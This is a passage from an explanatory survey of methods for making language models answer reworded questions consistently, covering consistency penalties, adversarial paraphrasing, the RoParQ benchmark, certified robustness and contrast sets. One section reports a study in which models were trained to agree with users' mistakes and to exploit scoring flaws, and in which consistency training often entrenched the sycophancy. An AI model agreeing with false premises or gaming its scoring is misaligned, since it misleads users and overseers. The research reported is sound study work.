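Here *q* is the original question and *q*′ a paraphrase, while *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers in each case. The error on a question is −log of the probability of the right answer. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much agreement counts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

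KL(*p*, *p*′) = sum over answers *i* of *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*) / *p*′(*i*))

It is zero only if the two sets are identical (*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 90% for the original wording and 60% for a paraphrase. Using natural logarithms, the errors are 0.105 and 0.511. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. If λ is 1, the total loss is 0.842. Training changes the parameters to reduce this total. Raising the probability for the paraphrase to 90% would reduce it to 0.211.

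The model could also reach agreement by becoming less sure of its answer to the original question. If it gave "no" a probability of 70% in both cases, the loss would be 0.713 for any λ. This is lower than the loss for the 90% and 60% model when λ exceeds about 0.43. The penalty would also be zero if the model gave "no" only 10% in both cases, and only the two error terms would raise the loss.

A very large λ therefore harms performance. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested PPCL, a published method of this kind, on the smallest Qwen model. The model's average score stayed at about 0.5 with λ between 0.1 and 10, but fell to 0.35 when λ was 100.

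The ordinary divergence depends on which wording comes first. Swapping the two in the example changes it from 0.226 to 0.311. PPCL therefore uses a symmetrical penalty, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each wording's probabilities with the average of the two sets and takes the mean of the two results, 0.063 in the example. With more than two wordings, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) averages this divergence over every pair, so five wordings require ten comparisons.

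Written answers are harder to compare because no computer can add up the probabilities of every possible sentence, so developers usually compare the probabilities token by token. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) cautions that its own token-by-token penalty doesn't guarantee matching answers, and leaves open whether reducing the penalty brings the final answers closer together.

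In Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison, the penalty usually added little. Training on varied wordings alone reduced disagreement two- to fivefold on tasks like those in the training data. For the two Llama models, the penalty reduced it further on those tasks, but not on new kinds of task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was a partial exception, because by a second measure of accuracy the penalty gave it the best results both on average and on its worst wording.

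### Agreement without right answers

Some methods train models without using correct answers. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. If a model answers "no" to eight of ten wordings of a question, they train it to answer "no" to the other two, and they skip any question without a majority. On 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average and F1 scores by 8.9%.

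Training a model to give its majority answer to every wording of a question works when that answer is usually right. If the model misunderstands eight wordings and answers two correctly, the same training teaches it to answer those two incorrectly as well.

Africa and Mani (2026) studied this risk at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained models to have particular faults, then applied seven methods that encourage consistency without using correct answers. One fault was agreeing with users' mistakes, such as a suggestion that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7.

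Consistency training reduced this fault in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse. It was much better at suppressing some other faults, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies with the wording and strengthen behaviour that doesn't. A chatbot that reliably accepts false premises could therefore accept them even more often after this training.

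### Training on the most harmful wording

Adversarial training looks for the version of a question that causes the largest error and trains the model on that one:

loss = maximum, over all *q*′ in *R*(*q*), of the error on *q*′

*R*(*q*) is the set of allowed rewordings of a question *q*. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30% on five wordings. If the error is the negative natural log of that probability, the average error is 0.40, but the error on the last wording is 1.20. Adversarial training trains the model on the last wording until another wording has the highest error.

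The difficulty is searching through all the rewordings. If each word in a ten-word question has eight possible substitutes, there are 9^10 versions, or about 3.5 billion. Image researchers can search more efficiently by changing each pixel's colour slightly, but a word like "flight" can't be changed gradually into "plane".

Fu and Barez (2025) get around this with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which slightly changes the numbers that represent the question inside the model. According to Hejabi and colleagues, it improved worst-case results by about 0.5% to 4%. A rewriter trained to cause errors, like that of Yu and colleagues, could also supply the difficult wordings. Either way, a search for rewordings that cause errors can easily find ones that change the question's meaning, so checking the meaning matters more here than with ordinary paraphrases.

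### RoParQ

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) presented a new test of whether models answer reworded questions alike, and a way of training models to pass it. The multiple-choice questions come from three existing benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU, ARC and CommonsenseQA) and one of mathematics (MathQA). Choi removed questions that relied on a passage, contained a blank, or had fewer than ten words or more than three sentences.

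Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every remaining question. Their prompts included the answer options and the right answer, with instructions to keep the meaning exactly the same. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. This left 3,134 general knowledge questions and 7,140 mathematics questions, about a third of those paraphrased.

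Choi doesn't report having people check the paraphrases. The evidence for their quality is Llama's similar overall accuracy on all three wordings, at 77% to 79% for general knowledge and 54% to 60% for mathematics. But similar averages don't rule out faults in individual paraphrases, and the filter probably raised the share of faulty ones, because a paraphrase that changes a question's meaning is likely to produce inconsistent answers. If 3% of questions had a faulty paraphrase and all of these passed the filter, they would make up about 9% of the final set.

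The consistency measure, XParaCon, starts with the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question:

XParaCon = −log2(average standard deviation over all questions)

If a model answers correctly in all eight orders for two wordings and in four for the third, its accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. A model that did this on every question would score 2.1. Each extra point means the average standard deviation has halved.

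Choi tested ten models as released, then retrained the three smallest. These three learned to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still right before choosing it.

| Model | General knowledge, % correct | XParaCon | Mathematics, % correct | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 | 2.19 | 73.8 | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 79.8 | 2.63 | 68.5 | 2.32 |
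| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9 | 3.22 | 86.3 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2 | 3.27 | 93.4 | 3.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 | 2.66 | 34.4 | 2.73 |
| Mistral 7B, retrained | 73.5 | 2.85 | 40.5 | 2.62 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5 | 3.12 | 89.9 | 3.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 | 2.85 | 94.2 | 4.49 |
| Qwen3 4B, retrained | 82.1 | 2.92 | 95.1 | 4.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6 | 3.14 | 93.5 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 3.38 | 91.5 | 4.41 |
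| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1 | 3.34 | 94.1 | 4.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 3.43 | 95.9 | 5.16 |

Choi concludes that retraining made small models comparable to much larger ones. This overstates the gains on general knowledge. When the results are converted back to standard deviations, Llama 8B closed about half the gap to Llama 70B, and Qwen3 4B closed about a quarter of the gap to Qwen3 30B. On mathematics, Qwen3 4B scored well above Qwen3 30B after retraining, but it was already ahead beforehand.

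Llama's improvement may also be inflated, because Choi chose questions on which Llama was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would disturb that pattern and make its answers look more consistent. Choi did not use Mistral or Qwen to select the questions, and their gains on general knowledge were much smaller.

Retraining didn't always improve both accuracy and consistency. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but got 5 percentage points fewer answers right, while Mistral got more right but became less consistent. Before retraining, Mistral was more consistent than Llama even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly.

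The retrained models were also tested with different instructions, which required them to write a paraphrase before answering. Choi doesn't report how the original models would have done with these instructions, so some of the gain may come from the instructions alone. Writing the paraphrase also brings back part of the delay that training was supposed to avoid.

### What can be proved

Tests can reveal wordings that make a model fail, but they can't prove that there are none. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found a way to prove that a model passes on every wording made by replacing words with substitutes from a fixed list for each word.

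A model represents a word as a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the method finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each number in the next layer could take, and repeats this for each layer up to the output.

For example, suppose a classifier's output is 2*a* − 3*b*, and a positive result means "favourable". If the substitutes allow *a* to range from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.2, the lowest output is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.2. Since this is positive, no combination of substitutes can change the result, and the program didn't have to try them one by one. This matters because a typical film review in the researchers' tests had 10^31 possible versions.

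Jia and colleagues trained models to keep these ranges narrow. On film reviews attacked by word substitution, the models classified 75% of the texts correctly, compared with 35% for models trained on altered examples and 8% for models trained normally. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 75%, 71% and 41%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same approach to changes to individual characters as well as synonym substitutions.

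None of these tests involved answering open questions, and the models were small. The ranges get wider with every layer because they include combinations of values that no real word produces. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they are already too wide to be useful for BERT, which is tiny compared with today's chatbots. Other methods avoid this problem, including one described in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) that works with any model, but they can reduce ordinary accuracy. SAFER, for example, lowered it from 96% to 82% while adding some robustness.

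The proof can't cover free rewording because it needs a complete description of the allowed changes, and nobody can list every way of asking a question. It also doesn't establish that the list is sensible. If "Celexa" and "Celebrex" were listed as substitutes for each other, a certified model would have to treat the two drugs alike.

### Changes that should alter the answer

With every method in this section, a model that learns to ignore differences in wording may also learn to ignore an added "not". Machine-made training data could teach it to do so. People who rated a sample of Gan and Ng's generated paraphrases judged only 78% to have the same meaning as the original. Gan and Ng removed the bad paraphrases from the test set, but nobody checked the ones used for training, which had passed a looser automatic filter.

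Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) test for this with contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of very similar examples that mostly need different answers. Experts create these examples by making small edits by hand, such as changing "shortest" to "longest" or reversing the order of two events. They don't look at any model's answers while editing, so the edits don't target one model's weaknesses.

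The researchers made contrast sets for ten collections and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows five collections of questions. Scores are accuracy or F1, depending on the collection, and the last column shows worst-case accuracy.

| Collection | Original questions | Edited questions | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
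| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The edited questions weren't much harder for people. The researchers' own scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref and from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES.

These results show that models already missed changes in meaning after ordinary training. They don't show that training on paraphrases makes models miss more of them, because Gardner and colleagues didn't compare models with and without that training. Neither Gan and Ng nor Choi tested this, because all their altered questions were meant to keep the same answer. Negation tests by Yoon and colleagues in 2026 showed that more recent models still miss such changes, but those tests didn't isolate the effect of consistency training.

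Contrastive training is meant to prevent the problem by pulling together a model's internal representations of prompts that mean the same thing and pushing apart those of prompts that look alike but mean different things. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that one such method, CoIN, separated the prompts clearly when the right answers were attached. When the model had only the prompt, as it does in use, the separation was slight for the Qwen models, and for the Llama models it was worse than after the best ordinary training on varied wordings.

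A developer can check whether retraining has made a model ignore meaningful changes by running paraphrases and contrast sets before and after. If the model gives the original and edited questions the same answer more often in both sets, it has probably started to ignore those changes. Gardner and colleagues usually needed one to three minutes per edit, so 1,000 edited questions took about 17 to 50 hours.

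### Whether the gains carry over to other changes

Real users will word questions in ways the training data did not include. Hejabi and colleagues tested for this by training a model on one collection and testing it on another. F1 scores rose in 74 of 80 combinations, and agreement rose in 64 of them. Training on only five or ten prompt formats also improved results on formats the model had not seen.

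This seems to conflict with Sadrieh and Štefánik's finding that the benefit of the penalty disappeared on new tasks, but the two studies used different baselines. Hejabi and colleagues compared their trained model with the original one, while Sadrieh and Štefánik compared training with the penalty to other training on varied wordings. Both results could be true if training on many wordings helps on new tasks and the penalty adds little to that benefit.

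There is less evidence on whether this training helps with other kinds of change. Hejabi and colleagues describe tests in which CoIN, trained on paraphrases, raised average accuracy by 2.5% on altered instructions that also included typos and random added text. Such gains may not occur everywhere, since training the older request classifiers described earlier on machine-made paraphrases didn't improve their accuracy even on paraphrases written by people. A developer who expects speech errors should therefore train and test on them.

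### Larger models and longer reasoning

Choosing a larger model often improves consistency and accuracy more than retraining a small one. In Choi's tests, moving from Llama 8B to 70B halved the average standard deviation on general knowledge, from 0.22 to 0.11, and raised accuracy by almost 9 points. Retraining the 8B model reduced the deviation to 0.16 and raised accuracy by less than 2 points. But moving from 70B to 405B hardly changed consistency on general knowledge, so increasing size seems to bring diminishing returns.

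Size doesn't reliably predict sensitivity to wording across model families either. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests with ordinary training, the gap between the best and worst wordings was half as large for the 8-billion-parameter Llama as for the 1-billion one (0.21 against 0.42), but for Qwen it was slightly larger in the bigger model. After training on varied wordings, the smallest Qwen scored 0.449 on its worst wording, above the 0.416 of a Qwen 13 times its size that had learned from one wording per collection. The larger model still scored higher on average. Training on varied wordings may therefore help an assistant that has to run on a phone, since it doesn't require a larger model.

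There is less evidence that longer reasoning makes answers to reworded questions more consistent. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both parts of Choi's test, although Claude may have had an advantage because it wrote some of the paraphrases. In Yu and colleagues' tests, R1 did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3 when a question was reworded. Neither study compared the same model with reasoning on and off.

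Developers who can't retrain a model can put a few solved examples in the prompt. With four examples, the larger Qwen averaged 0.660, close to the 0.673 from the best training on varied wordings. The larger Llama scored only 0.375, compared with 0.639 after ordinary training.

It isn't clear how much targeted training would help the strongest current models. Neither Choi nor Sadrieh and Štefánik retrained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The larger Llama was the least sensitive model in the 2026 comparison, and also the one whose worst score often fell after training with varied wordings.
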